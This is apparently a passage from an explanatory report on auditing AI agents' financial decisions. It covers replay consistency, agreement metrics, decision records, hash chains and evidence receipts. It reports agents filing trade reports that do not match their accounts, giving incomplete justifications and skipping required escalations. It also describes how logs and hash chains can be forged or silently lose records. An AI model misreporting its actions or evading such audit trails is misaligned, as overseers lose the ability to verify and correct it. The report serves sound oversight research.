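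Language models acting as judges have the same problem if a company asks them to rate how correct an explanation is. Three judges rated 84 to 89% of the explanations 4 or 5 out of 5 for correctness, and these ratings scored between 0.56 and 0.62. Arunkumar also asked the judges whether the request would succeed if the person changed exactly the facts the explanation gave as reasons. On this question, GPT-6 Luna scored 0.97 and Gemma 4 31B scored 0.92, but Qwen3.8 27B scored only 0.67.

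If the rules exist as software, a bank doesn't need a judge, because it can calculate the answer. A judge is more useful when the rules exist only as text, but then the bank has no exact answers to check the judge's verdicts against. Qwen's score shows that the bank can't assume a recent model is reliable. A sensible precaution would be to test the judge first on similar rules that already exist as software.

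Models that apply the rules themselves can also reach a correct decision without fully justifying it. *RGDT-Bench* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gave six models written rules and case facts from four areas, including contracts and government regulations, and compared their reasoning with a list of everything a complete justification had to cover. In one example, a model correctly rejects a claim but cites a missed deadline that a valid waiver had excused. The real ground for rejection was that the policy didn't cover the claim. On average across the models, 40.2% of correct decisions had incomplete justifications. The rate was 24.8% for the best model and 76.7% for the worst.

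Zhao and colleagues then tried 17 existing evaluators, and the best scored only 0.577 at telling complete justifications from incomplete ones. The labels contain mistakes (human reviewers agreed with them 84.2% of the time), which may make the evaluators look slightly worse than they are. Even so, the result supports Arunkumar's finding that a general request to judge an explanation isn't enough. An incomplete justification may still be faithful, however, because the model may have considered the waiver without mentioning it.

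### Leaving the decision to the rules

These results suggest having software make the decision and work out every reason for a refusal, so that the language model only writes the reasons up. When Arunkumar did this with three small models, their explanations gave recourse in 95% of cases on average. Gemma 3 12B's rate rose from 23% to over 99%.

That works if the facts are already in a database. More often, a model first has to find them in documents. *Hybrid AI Patterns* (2026) describes a design in which the model reads one document and answers one question about it in a fixed format. Ordinary software checks what it can, such as whether a quotation appears in the document, and stores the answer. The system then applies rules to accept or reject the proposed fact and records the reason. If the document is later found to be invalid, the system withdraws everything that depended on it.

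Evidence about how well such designs work comes mainly from the people who built them. Hölter, Geis and colleagues (2026), in *A decision-basis contract for auditable LLM-assisted medical billing verification*, built a system that checks medical bills in these steps:

1. Software finds the fee catalogue that was valid on the day of treatment.
2. It checks that the billed codes exist, that their quantities are within the limits, and that no two of them exclude each other.
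3. For each billed item, a language model reads the doctor's notes and answers that they support the item, contradict it or lack required information.
4. An answer of "support" or "contradict" must come with a quotation. The software discards any quotation that doesn't appear word for word in the notes, and if none remains, it marks the item as incomplete.
5. A fixed rule combines the results. The bill passes only if every item has support and all the checks in step 2 succeed.

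An auditor can trace a rejected bill to a particular rule, contradiction or missing detail. The software rejects any bill that breaks a quantity limit, however good the model's explanation sounds.

Hölter and colleagues compared this system with asking the model to do the whole job. They used 36 invented cases, which Claude Fable 5 drafted and two of the researchers edited, and ran each of four models once.

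| Model | Correct, model alone | Correct, with rules | Wrongly accepted, model alone | Wrongly accepted, with rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 35 | 28 | 0 | 0 |
| MedGemma 27B | 19 | 22 | 14 | 5 |
| Qwen3 14B | 32 | 33 | 2 | 0 |
| Qwen3 4B | 32 | 28 | 0 | 1 |

The rules greatly reduced MedGemma's wrongful acceptances, but two of the four models did worse overall with them. The software also threw out some correct answers because the model hadn't supplied a valid quotation. A hospital might accept this, since those cases can go to a person, but the test is no reason to expect that adding rules will make a system more accurate in general.

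All four models were also better at identifying items that lacked required information when the prompt listed the details the notes had to contain. Of the 14 such items, Gemma identified 13 with the list and 7 without it.

### Re-deriving a decision from its record

If the stored record is detailed enough, an auditor can check how the system reached a decision without running it again. *Brain API* (Chernov, 2026) proposes a decision artifact, which records the options a system considered, how each fared under the rules, and which one it chose. Given a request, the prototype removes the options that break a rule, ranks the others and picks the best.

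Chernov tested the prototype on rules that decide whether a company's servers should run a piece of software. The rules and correct verdicts came from a public library called Gatekeeper, which makes the test more independent than if Chernov had written them. For ten rules, the library supplied a compliant and a noncompliant version of the software, and the prototype chose the compliant one every time. Chernov then asked what an auditor could learn from the resulting artifact and from an ordinary admission log, which records one proposal and its verdict.

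| Question | Decision artifact | Admission log |
|---|---|---|
| Did the system admit the request? | Yes | Yes |
| Which option did it use? | Yes | No |
| What else did it consider? | Yes | No |
| Why did it reject each alternative that it rejected? | Yes | Yes |
| Was a compliant alternative available? | Yes | No |
| Can an auditor re-derive the decision? | Yes | No |

The score of six to two is a little misleading. Chernov chose the questions, and an admission controller is never given any alternatives, so its log can't contain them. A system with a different job would have a different log. The questions about alternatives would still be useful for Calder Joinery, because an auditor or the owner might want to know whether the bank also considered a smaller loan.

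Chernov answered the last question from the artifact alone, by selecting the highest-ranked option that had passed the rules and comparing it with the prototype's choice. The two matched in all ten decisions. But this check takes the recorded passes and failures as given. If the artifact wrongly records that an option passed, the auditor will re-derive the same wrong choice and find a match. Chernov's conclusion that an auditor can verify a decision without the engine, the policies or the original inputs is therefore too strong.

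A stronger check in the Calder Joinery case would rerun the decision using the original application and the version of the rules in force that day. The prototype's artifacts don't contain enough for that, because they identify the request but not its parameters, and they give a rule's version only in the message about a violation. Even a complete record would support this check only if nobody could have altered it unnoticed.

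### Rules that choose the evidence

Explicit rules can also govern the search for evidence, while a language model writes the answer. Lunyakin tested the logged search system from *Auditable by Construction* on 145 questions about companies' financial reports and compared it with BM25, a standard method that ranks passages by the words they share with the question. A small model, Qwen3 8B, wrote all the answers.

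The logged search produced no more correct answers than BM25. An automatic marker that accepted only exact matches or equal numbers passed 11.0% of answers with the logged search, 11.7% with BM25 and 4.1% with no documents. Another language model, marking 30 questions more leniently, accepted 30% of answers with the logged search and 23% with BM25, but the sample is too small to establish a difference.

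In Lunyakin's test, the new logged search was better at citing its sources than BM25, with an F1 score of 0.515 compared with 0.463. F1 combines the share of citations that were right with the share of the right sources that the answer cited. The logged search also never selected evidence about the wrong company, which BM25 did for 16.8% of its selections. For example, when asked about Amazon's 2019 net income, BM25 ranked a page from Nike's annual report first.

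None of the evidence came from the wrong company, because a rule forbids the search to cross from one company to another. Lunyakin acknowledges that someone could add a similar filter to BM25, and plans to test that. The rule about dates was looser, and when a question named a period, 20.5% of the evidence came from the wrong one. The log showed that this happened because the system treated the period as a preference rather than a requirement.

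The system could trace all 426 pieces of evidence to a company, a filing and a page, yet most of the answers were wrong. The search was also easier than it would be in a real company because there were only 189 passages to choose from.

### What the rules don't settle

A rule applied to a wrong fact gives a wrong decision, and the check on quotations catches only some wrong facts. All five of MedGemma's wrongful acceptances had real quotations for every billed item, because the software would otherwise have blocked them, but the quotations didn't justify the conclusion. Calder Joinery's agent could make the same kind of mistake by quoting the line for gross profit as evidence of the firm's cash flow. The line would be on page 3 and the division would be correct, but the coverage would be wrong. Someone has to compare the quotation with what the rule requires, at least for a sample of cases.

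The rules themselves may also be wrong. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) describes a system in which a language model translates legislation into formal rules, which are then applied by a constraint solver (software that evaluates logical conditions). Every decision traces back to a clause in the legislation. But the solver guarantees only that the decision follows from the model's rules, and a link to the right clause doesn't establish that the model translated it correctly.

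Translating a written policy into formal rules can go badly. *Auditing the Hand-Written Inputs of Learned Access Control* (2026) had Claude models and others do this for access policies, sentence by sentence. Claude Opus 5.5 produced rules for 12 of 13 restrictions from a policy on business documents, and the audit rated 11 of those rules unsound. Another participant, not a Claude model and presumably a person, also had 11 of 12 rules rated unsound.

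Chernov's experience suggests why such mistakes are hard to notice. The first version of the prototype's rules agreed with Gatekeeper's verdicts in only 37 of 42 cases. All five errors involved exemptions, which the rule format couldn't express properly. After a correction, all 42 agreed. Chernov's second set of rules was meant to forbid anything that no rule allowed, but the prototype allowed anything that no rule forbade. Both problems came to light because someone else's rules and verdicts were available for comparison. A bank can make a similar comparison by running its rules on applications that experienced loan officers have already decided, and looking closely at the exceptions.

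Some criteria don't fit into rules at all. Chernov's improved format could express 28 of Gatekeeper's 49 policies, and a richer format could express more, but it wouldn't help with a decision that the bank has deliberately left open. *Hybrid AI Patterns* advises against its document-reading design when nobody knows how to specify the decision itself. For example, under clause 4.2 of Calder Joinery's bank, software can establish that the coverage is 1.10, that the firm has pledged equipment, and that an officer may therefore make an exception, but it can't work out whether the officer should. If the bank asks an agent for a recommendation on that point, the rules can't show whether the agent's stated reasons are the real ones, so the auditor has to return to counterfactual tests.

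## If the agent is run again, does it reach the same decision in the same way?

An auditor who doubts the decision to refuse Calder Joinery a loan can run the agent several more times on the same file. If the agent refuses the loan every time, the stored decision was probably not due to chance. If it approves the loan in some runs, the refusal was partly due to chance, and the stored reasons won't show that.

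An auditor may ask to have a decision repeated long after it was made. Han (2026), in *Governing Agentic AI in FinTech*, describes a bank whose agent rejects a loan and a federal examiner who asks for the rationale six months later. By then, the provider may have updated the model. In Han's experiment with credit data, a routine update changed one applicant's score by only 0.0092, enough to move it across the approval threshold. An auditor with only the updated model could not have reproduced the refusal.

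### What runs again, and what stays fixed

Replay means running the agent again on the same case under stated conditions and comparing the records. In a live rerun, the agent calls its tools again. If Calder Joinery has repaid a debt since the refusal, the agent may now correctly recommend approval. To test whether the agent itself is stable, the tester freezes the tool responses so that the same request returns the same data as before. Khatchadourian (2026), in *Replayable Financial Agents*, warns that a list of recorded responses isn't enough, because the agent may make a new request. The tester needs a rule for such requests, or a copy of the database as it was at the time of the original run. If the agent can change data, the tester also has to reset everything between runs.

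Some recording tools also replay the model's responses. *Chronicle* (2026) reproduced six recorded failures identically, 20 times each, without calling a model. This helps programmers test the software around the model. But the model makes no decision in such a replay, so a perfect match is no evidence that it would decide the same way again. *NovaFabric* (2026), another recorder for agents, offers a similar replay and treats rerunning a prompt on a hosted model a month later as a new experiment.

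For a rerun with a live model, the tester has to hold these things fixed, or at least record them:

- the application and the data behind it;
- the model version and the system that runs it;
- the prompt and the tool definitions;
- the settings that control randomness, as the software actually sent them;
- the rule for when the agent stops, and the software that extracts a decision from its text.

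A bank that rents a model can't hold everything on this list constant. *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (2025) notes that commercial providers change their systems without notice, which can alter the output even when the customer's settings stay the same.

### Why temperature zero isn't enough

A language model gives every possible next token a probability and then picks one. The temperature setting controls how random the pick is, and at zero the model always takes the most probable token. At higher temperatures, a fixed seed (the starting value for the random-number generator) makes the random picks repeatable. Neither setting guarantees the same text, because the probabilities can vary slightly between runs.

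An agent's output can vary between runs because computers round numbers, so the order in which they add numbers can affect the result. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits. If it adds 4 to 1,000, it gets 1,004 and rounds this to 1,000. Adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. But if it adds the two 4s first and then the 1,000, it gets 1,008 and rounds this to 1,010. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains why the order changes on a hosted model. The provider's server processes several customers' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch can determine how the server groups its additions. An agent's output can therefore depend on how busy the provider is.

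These differences are tiny, and they matter mainly when two tokens are almost equally likely. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found significant variation for tokens with probabilities between 0.2 and 0.8, and almost none for those with probabilities near 0 or 1. But once one token differs, the model continues from a different text, and an agent may then run a different search. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) collected thousands of outputs from OpenAI's models with fixed seeds and found that they still diverged, though at only a few positions.

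A bank that runs its own model has more control, but *AgentFairBench* (2026) reports that identical requests led to different actions even with a local copy of Llama 3.1 8B at temperature zero. The problem can be solved. According to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026), engineers at Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the relevant calculations so that batch size no longer affects them, and got identical output from a small model in 1,000 runs. Their first version reduced the system's throughput by about 61.5%.

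Output varies much more between runs in some systems than in others. Khatchadourian and Franco (2025), in *LLM Output Drift*, gave five models three financial tasks: answering questions about banks' annual reports, writing a short client message, and turning a request into a database query. They ran each task 16 times per model at each of two temperatures, 480 runs in all, and counted outputs as the same only if the text was identical. At temperature zero with a fixed seed, the two smallest models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, were consistent every time. Llama 3.3 70B was 75% consistent on the annual reports and 100% on the other two tasks. GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, was 12.5% consistent on each task.

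Khatchadourian and Franco's conclusion that large models are unsuitable for regulated work goes too far. Even a perfect score in 16 runs is compatible with a true consistency rate of 81%, and the five models differ in much more than size. *Beyond Reproducibility* found similar amounts of numerical variation in different models. *Evaluating LLM Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability* (2026), where agents judged whether investment returns were predictable, found more consistency in the models that are presumably larger. Three runs on the same data all agreed in 70 to 85% of cases for three leading commercial models, but in only 15 to 45% for Qwen3-32B, which is presumably much smaller.

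An auditor also doesn't need the text to be identical across runs. If the agent writes that Calder Joinery's coverage is "too low" in one run and "insufficient" in the next, the wording differs but the decision and the reason are the same.

### Measuring agreement

For an agent, it makes more sense to compare the decisions and the steps that led to them separately. Khatchadourian (2026), in *DFAH-Bench*, does this by finding the most common result for each case and calculating the share of runs that match it. For a case with N runs,

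decision agreement = max n(d) / N

path agreement = max n(p) / N

where n(d) is the number of runs that reached decision d, n(p) is the number that followed path p, and "max" selects the most common decision or path. Suppose an auditor runs the Calder Joinery file five times and gets four refusals and one approval. Decision agreement is 4/5, or 0.8. If only two runs used the same tools in the same order, path agreement is 2/5, or 0.4.

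A path can be only the names of the tools in order, or it can also include what the agent sent to each tool and what the tool returned. Comparing more detail can lower the agreement between runs. For example, if one run searches the bank statements for January and another searches them for June, those steps match by tool name but differ in input.

*Replayable Financial Agents* uses a stricter measure, unanimity, which is the share of cases in which every run agrees. This depends heavily on how often the tester repeats each case. If an agent returns one decision 90% of the time and another 10% of the time, and the runs are independent, all k runs agree with probability

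0.9ᵏ + 0.1ᵏ

| Runs per case | Chance that all runs agree | Expected decision agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 73% | 91% |
| 8 | 43% | 90% |

The agent is equally stable in both rows. A vendor who wants a flattering unanimity figure only has to run fewer repeats.

### Same decision, different path

Khatchadourian calculated unanimity for 2,957 runs of agents on two tasks with 50 invented cases each. In compliance triage, the agent uses a sanctions check, a customer profile and a risk score to investigate a suspicious transaction, then dismisses the alert, escalates it or investigates further. In data operations, it looks into a faulty record and decides whether to fix, quarantine or escalate it. The table shows some of the results.

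| Model and task | Runs per case | Same decision | Same set of tools | Same order of tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4, data | 3 | 84% | 56% | 26% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, compliance | 3 | 82% | 100% | 44% |
| Claude Opus 4, data (25 cases) | 3 | 64% | 36% | 20% |
| GPT-OSS 20B, compliance | 8 | 86% | 100% | 92% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, compliance | 8 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

On the data task, Sonnet 4 reached the same decision in all three runs on 42 of the 50 cases, but it used its tools in the same order on only 13. In three compliance cases, by contrast, GPT-OSS 20B used the same tools in the same order every time but changed its decision.

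The 84% is weaker evidence of stability than it looks, because an agent that gives nearly every case the same answer will appear stable. Sonnet 4's most common decision was "quarantine" in 49 of the 50 cases, and the software also recorded "quarantine" whenever it couldn't find a decision in the agent's text. Han reports a similar problem in credit applications, where a system can be perfectly reproducible but no longer able to tell applicants apart.

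The study is descriptive, and the models are old. Khatchadourian left out two configurations with only two cases each and a third task, on investment portfolios, whose totals and labels were inconsistent. The remaining configurations differ in their settings as well as their models, so the table can't establish that the model itself makes Qwen more stable than Claude.

For *DFAH-Bench*, he reran both tasks on 23 July 2026 with newer models and more detailed records. GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5 handled each case three times. The tools always gave the same answer to the same request, so changes in the data couldn't explain any differences. These are average agreement rates, not unanimity:

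| What had to match | GPT-5.6 Terra | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | 95.1% | 94.2% |
| Tools, in order | 69.4% | 66.9% |
| Tools, inputs and results, in order | 51.5% | 45.0% |

With three runs, agreement can't fall below 33.3%, because at least one run always matches the most common result. Sonnet 5's 45% is therefore fairly close to the minimum. Sonnet 5 also wasn't clearly more stable than Sonnet 4, whose earlier runs scored 94.3% for decisions and 73.3% for tools in order on the same measure, although the settings were different.

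Ten of the 200 groups of runs are missing from these results because one run in each had an invalid record. This left Sonnet 5 with 44 data cases, one below the minimum that Khatchadourian had planned. The gap between decision agreement and path agreement doesn't depend on these exclusions. Even if the runs in Sonnet 5's six missing cases had never agreed on the decision and had always agreed on the path, decision agreement would still be about 90% and full path agreement below 50%.

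### Three runs of case DQ-003

One of Sonnet 5's data cases shows what a comparison of decisions and tool names can miss. The case concerns a record that lacks a CUSIP, the code that identifies a US security. In all three runs, the agent looked up the details of the error, checked the reference data, searched for earlier fixes, and escalated the case to a person. The searches for earlier fixes were not all the same:

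| Run | Search for earlier fixes | What came back | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Missing code, with "corporate actions" in the search term | Nothing | Escalate |
| 2 | Missing code, with "lookup" in the search term | A record of 50 earlier cases that ended in escalation | Escalate |
| 3 | Same as run 2 | Same as run 2 | Escalate |

Decision agreement and tool-name agreement are both 1. Full path agreement is only 1/3, because the agent also worded its reason for the escalation differently each time. Without that free text, runs 2 and 3 would match and path agreement would be 2/3. The low figure therefore reflects both a difference in evidence and differences in wording that may not matter.

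The difference in evidence would matter to an auditor checking a justification. The reason "We escalated 50 similar cases" would be supported in run 2 but not in run 1. If the bank had stored run 1 and the auditor's rerun matched run 2, the auditor might think the original decision was based on evidence that the agent never saw. Khatchadourian found no sign that either run produced a better decision.

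### When a different path matters

Many changes of path are harmless, such as when Calder Joinery's agent reads the bank statements after the accounts instead of before them. In *DFAH-Bench*'s older records, 627 groups of runs had unanimous decisions, and the path varied in 122 of them. Of those 122 groups, 17 differed only in the order of the tools. In another 58, the agent called the same tools a different number of times, and in the remaining 47 it used different tools. In most of those 47, the difference involved a check or an action, such as an escalation, and not just a lookup.

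In a case from *Replayable Financial Agents*, a trade had a negative price. Sonnet 4 chose to quarantine it in all three runs, but called the tool to escalate it to a person in only one. If the bank's policy requires a person to see such cases, two of the three runs broke it, and an auditor couldn't tell this from the decision alone.

Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, tested which differences between runs predict mistakes. Six models performed 19 office tasks, such as finding an email and scheduling a meeting, ten times each. For each model and task, Yagubyan scored how similar the runs were, with 1 meaning identical. The sequence of tools the agents used scored 0.87 on average, and the inputs they gave those tools scored 0.69. Agents succeeded in 90.2% of runs when their tool sequences were consistent, compared with 61.2% when they were not. Success rates did not differ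 significantly with how consistent the inputs were.

Yagubyan concludes that varying inputs are harmless. That may be true when the agent searches for "alice" instead of "Alice", but in DQ-003 a different search term changed the evidence. The scoring also covered only whether the agent completed the task, not what its answer was based on. Hard tasks may cause both the changes in tool sequence and the failures. If so, making an agent's tool sequence more consistent wouldn't make the agent more accurate.

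Underspecified requests, like "Help me prepare for my meetings tomorrow", lowered the similarity of inputs from 0.72 to 0.52. A bank might see the same effect when it asks an agent whether a pledged machine justifies an exception, because clause 4.2 doesn't specify how to decide.

A bank can reduce this variation by prescribing the steps. In another *DFAH-Bench* test, two small models had to use the same four tools in every case. Each model ran 50 cases eight times. In every group of eight runs with complete records, the decision, the inputs and the results were identical.

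### Seven runs of a finance agent

The agents in these experiments worked on invented cases with simulated tools. In *Can You Trust Your Finance Agent?*, Galeone, Park and colleagues (2026) tested an agent that does real research. It comes with the Vals Finance Agent Benchmark, runs on Claude Sonnet 4.5, and answers analysts' questions by searching the web and company filings. They replaced a paid search service with the US regulator's own, left the rest of the configuration unchanged, and ran the agent seven times on the same 18 questions.

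The answers had to meet 149 criteria in total. The agent met 123 in its best run and 105 in its worst, a difference of 12 percentage points. Between consecutive runs, 15 to 28 criteria changed from met to unmet or the reverse. The total cost also differed by up to 17% between consecutive runs, and one question cost more than five times as much as it had in the run before.

A language model graded the answers by voting three times on each criterion. Its votes rarely differed, so inconsistent grading probably explains little of the variation. But this was a live rerun, so changes in the search results may have caused some of the variation.

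The agent sometimes read a filing for the wrong financial period. It did this for Amazon in six of the seven runs, and for three other companies in only some runs. If Calder Joinery's agent had the same fault, it might use the 2024 accounts in the bank's stored run and the 2025 accounts in the auditor's rerun. It could then reach different decisions from the same instructions.

Galeone and colleagues also let optimisation software adjust the agent. The software accepted one change because the agent then met seven more criteria, but two runs of the unmodified agent had also differed by seven. A bank that tells its auditor it has fixed an agent should therefore be able to show more than one run from before the change and more than one from after it.

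### What a rerun can establish

Repeated runs measure how stable an agent is under the conditions the tester held fixed, and a few matching runs are weak evidence even of that. If Calder Joinery's agent had a 10% chance of approving the loan on each run, eight reruns would all end in refusal 43% of the time. The auditor would need 29 reruns to bring the chance of seeing only refusals below 5%.

An agent can also be consistently wrong, as *Recursive Semantic Divergence for LLM Agent Consistency* (2026) points out. In a *DFAH-Bench* test, two systems had to decide whether a banking agent could go ahead with an action, such as changing a customer's email address. Each judged 108 constructed situations three times. Jev, a system that selects from fixed categories, was more consistent, with 98.7% agreement against 93.1% for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. But only 54.5% of Jev's usable responses matched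 the rules, compared with 82.6% of DeepSeek's. Jev was wrong all three times in 46 situations, and DeepSeek in nine. Khatchadourian wrote the rules for this test himself, and some of the errors confuse blocking an action with sending it for review, although both stop the action. Even so, a bank that chose between the two systems on consistency alone would have picked the one that broke the rules more often.

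An unstated bias can also produce stable decisions. If an agent refuses every application from one ZIP code and approves identical ones from another, rerunning it on any of these applications will give the same decision.

A rerun that reaches a different decision from the one on file also needs careful interpretation. In the invented test of Calder Joinery's ZIP code, the agent approved the unchanged application in 30 of 100 runs. If a single rerun ended in approval, an auditor would have reason to run the case many more times and to ask why the bank lets an agent make a recommendation that it reverses so often, but no reason to think that someone falsified the record. The low coverage may have influenced the refusal, but it can't be the whole explanation if the agent approves the application with the same coverage in almost a third of the runs.

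These reruns can show how often the agent finds the right accounts or overlooks the pledged machine, but they can't show what it did on the day of the refusal. To find out which accounts it opened that day, an auditor needs the stored record.

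## What must be stored for a justification to be checked later?

An auditor can learn from Calder Joinery's stored justification what the agent claimed, but can't check the claims without the rest of the decision record. Each field that the bank fails to store leaves a different question open:

| Field | What the auditor can't find out without it |
|---|---|
| Application and other inputs | Whether the agent assessed the figures that the firm submitted |
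| Document versions | Whether page 3 of the accounts gave the same cash flow on the day of the decision |
| Model identifier | Whether a rerun uses the same model |
| Prompt | Whether the bank told the agent about the exception in clause 4.2 |
| Settings | Whether a different result in a rerun could come from different settings |
| Tool inputs and results | Which bank statements the agent searched, and what it found |
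| Errors | Whether an empty search result means that there were no overdrafts or that the search failed |
| Retries | Whether an earlier attempt ended in a different recommendation |
| Raw output | Whether the model itself wrote "decline", and whether it did so before giving reasons |
| Parsed decision | Which recommendation the bank's software passed to the loan officer |
| Justification | Which reasons the officer had when signing |
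| Human edits | Whether the agent or an employee wrote a particular reason |

Khatchadourian's protocol for replaying agents includes most of the fields about the run itself, but a bank can store a field in a way that misleads an auditor. If the bank keeps only a link to Calder Joinery's accounts, and the firm's accountant later uploads a corrected file, page 3 may show $70,000 when the auditor opens it. The auditor would then think the agent had misread a figure that it had read correctly. The bank could store a hash, a short code computed from the file's contents, but this would show only that the file had changed, not what it originally contained.

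If the bank doesn't store retries, a refusal may look more clear-cut than it was. For instance, the agent may have recommended approval on its first attempt but left out the confidence figure, so the software ran it again and got a refusal. Similarly, if the loan officer rewrites a reason and the bank overwrites the original, any later test of the agent's explanation will test the officer's wording instead.

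Records for long-running agents need one more field. These agents may shorten their earlier text to save space, and can lose instructions when they do. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) proposes recording which constraints survive each shortening, along with a pointer to the full text. Without that field, an auditor could find clause 4.2 in the original prompt and wrongly assume the agent still had it when it made its recommendation.

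### Defects in a researcher's own logs

Software can also fill these fields with wrong values. Khatchadourian disclosed several such defects in the logs of his earlier experiments on compliance alerts and faulty data records:

- The logs gave the temperature as zero for the Claude models, but the software had never sent that setting, so the models ran at the provider's default.
- The software didn't mark the default decisions, such as "quarantine", that it recorded when it couldn't find one in an agent's text.
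- For cases in which the decision varied between runs, the software rewrote the logs and left the lists of tool results empty.

Nobody can now identify the substituted decisions. For one model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Khatchadourian calculated that 16 substitutions in 300 runs could have been enough to erase the gap he had reported between decision agreement and path agreement. In later experiments, he treated a run without a readable decision as invalid. If Calder Joinery's bank defaulted to "decline" when it couldn't read a decision, a formatting error could produce a refusal that the model never recommended, and the auditor would need the raw output to notice.

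Even a readable answer can be lost this way. In one of his banking tests, three responses from Jev, the system that selects from fixed categories, each contained a valid choice, but the software recorded "review" because the probabilities listed in each response added up to 0.99 instead of 1.

The empty lists were a bigger problem because they affected the cases most worth investigating. Khatchadourian couldn't use those logs to check whether the evidence supported what the agents had written.

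### When every record has the same hole

Comparing several runs won't reveal a loss like this if every record lacks the same thing. Khatchadourian demonstrated the problem in September 2026 with eight invented cases in which an agent had to reconcile two amounts. In four cases, the agent had to fetch the amounts and the permitted difference with three tools. In the other four, the prompt gave these values, so the tools were optional. Two small models, Qwen 3.5 and Granite 4.1 3B, handled each case three times, for 48 runs in total. Each model made the same decision and the same tool calls in all three runs of a case.

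He then made copies of the records and deleted either the first tool call or all of them.

| Record | Path agreement | Flagged by a check for required tool names | Flagged by comparison with a completion log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 100% | 0 of 48 | 0 of 48 |
| First call deleted | 100% | 24 of 48 | 48 of 48 |
| All calls deleted | 100% | 24 of 48 | 48 of 48 |

Agreement stayed perfect because the records within each group lost the same calls. A check of the file format also accepted every altered record, since an empty list is still valid. The check for required names caught the 24 runs that needed tools but missed the 24 in which the models had called tools without having to. The completion log caught every deletion. The part of the software that runs the tools writes this log when a call finishes, before another part assembles the agent's record.

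Comparing a complete list with a shortened copy will always show a difference, so the perfect score is unsurprising. The failure of the other checks is more informative. The experiment can't show how often real recorders lose calls. Both logs also came from the same process, so a fault that affected both would go unnoticed. Khatchadourian recommends making the comparison before calculating any agreement rate.

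This kind of loss could make an accurate justification look false. If the bank's recorder always dropped the search of Calder Joinery's statements, the search would be missing from the records of the original run and every rerun. An auditor might then conclude that the agent had invented the three overdrafts. The database that holds the statements may keep its own access log, which would be better evidence than a second log from the agent's software.

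An account balance can also be used to check an agent's report, since the agent doesn't write it. *AStockArena* (Liu, Lai and colleagues, 2026) had 13 models trade ten Chinese stocks in simulated accounts over 82 trading days, and compared each agent's report with its orders, the system's responses and the change in its holdings. Qwen3 235B filed a valid report every time it traded, but 25% of those reports described trades that didn't match the account.

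Liu and colleagues found at least one gap at 73% of the points where an agent traded, across all models. This figure includes cases that couldn't be settled from the available records, so it isn't a rate of false reports. Most of the gaps concerned evidence, such as an important fact that the agent hadn't addressed.

### What a hash chain can prove

An auditor also needs to know whether anyone changed the record after the decision. Many logging systems use hash chains for this. A hash function such as SHA-256 turns a text of any length into a code of fixed length, and even a tiny change to the text gives a completely different code. In a chain, the hash of each record covers its own content and the hash of the record before it:

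hash 2 = SHA-256(hash 1 + record 2)

*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a simple version in which the word "GENESIS" stands in for the hash before the first record. With invented hashes of four characters (real ones usually have 64), part of the Calder Joinery log might look like this:

| Record | Content | Previous hash | Own hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Read cash flow of $55,000 on page 3 | GENESIS | 7c1e |
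| 2 | Calculated coverage of 1.10 | 7c1e | b902 |
| 3 | Recommended refusal | b902 | 45da |

Suppose an employee later changes $55,000 to $70,000 in record 1. When the auditor's software recalculates the first hash, it gets e3b8 instead of 7c1e. If the employee also replaces the stored hash with e3b8, record 2 no longer matches, because it still contains 7c1e. Correcting record 2 changes its hash, so record 3 no longer matches.

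Someone who can rewrite the entire log can recalculate all three hashes so that the forged chain passes the check. The check will also miss the deletion of record 3, because no later record depends on it. To detect either change, the auditor needs a copy of the last hash, 45da, from a place the forger couldn't reach. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a system that controls what agents may do, suggests write-protected storage or an external log for this. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) periodically puts a commitment to the log on a blockchain, although it notes that the EU AI Act's logging rule doesn't require cryptographic protection.

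A hash chain can show that a record hasn't changed since it was written, but it can't show that the record was accurate. If the agent wrote "three overdrafts" and the statements show only one, the record will still verify. *Policy-Controlled Offline-Verifiable Accountability for Cross-Organization Agent Messaging* (2026) acknowledges the same limit in its design, where a successful check doesn't establish that a message is correct or that the receiving system acted on it properly.

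The chain also can't reveal a record that the bank never wrote. In *ClaimReceipt*, Zhu and Chang (2026) addressed this by committing to a list of 30 test runs before the models started. When they withheld the final record of one run, the verifier reported that it could not confirm full coverage. A bank could register each application before the agent opens it, so that an auditor would notice a missing record.

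### Linking each reason to its evidence

Calder Joinery's second reason cites six months of bank statements. To check it quickly, an auditor needs a pointer to the lines that show the overdrafts, in the version of the statements the agent read. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026) describes a system that requires a pointer for every claim. Software compares an exact claim, such as an amount, with the stored value. If a claim needs interpretation, the system passes only the claim and the cited passage to a separate model. The system also stores the claims it rejects, so an auditor can check which of the agent's claims lacked adequate evidence.

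A correct pointer and a complete log may still belong to different runs. Suppose the agent assessed Calder Joinery in March and again in June, and the software attached the March justification to the June log. The cited page exists and nothing is missing from the log, but the agent didn't write that justification in that run. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Actions with Receipts*, guard against this with a receipt that ties together:

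- the claim and its exact position in the agent's output;
- the exact passage that the claim cites;
- the recorded events up to that output, in order;
- the version of the source and whether the agent had access to it.

A hash covers the combination, so replacing one part makes the check fail. The method detected 1,275 of 1,280 deliberate substitutions. When the researchers swapped one claim for another, a citation stored beside a separate log exposed only 18% of the swaps. Adding a shared run number raised this to 23%, and using the full receipt raised it to 99%.

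The researchers designed these substitutions themselves. The method also relies on a trustworthy recorder. If the recorder left out the search of the bank statements, the incomplete log would still get a valid receipt.

A valid receipt also doesn't mean that the passage supports the claim. The simplest test of support that Hu and colleagues tried accepts a claim if at least half of its distinct words appear in the passage. It would accept the claim "no overdrafts in the last six months" if the passage said "three overdrafts in the last six months". On 384 pairs of claims and passages that independent annotators had judged, this test accepted 32% of the unsupported claims. A stricter test, which looked for conflicts between the claim and the passage, accepted 7%, but the paper's figures imply that it also rejected about 15% of the supported claims.

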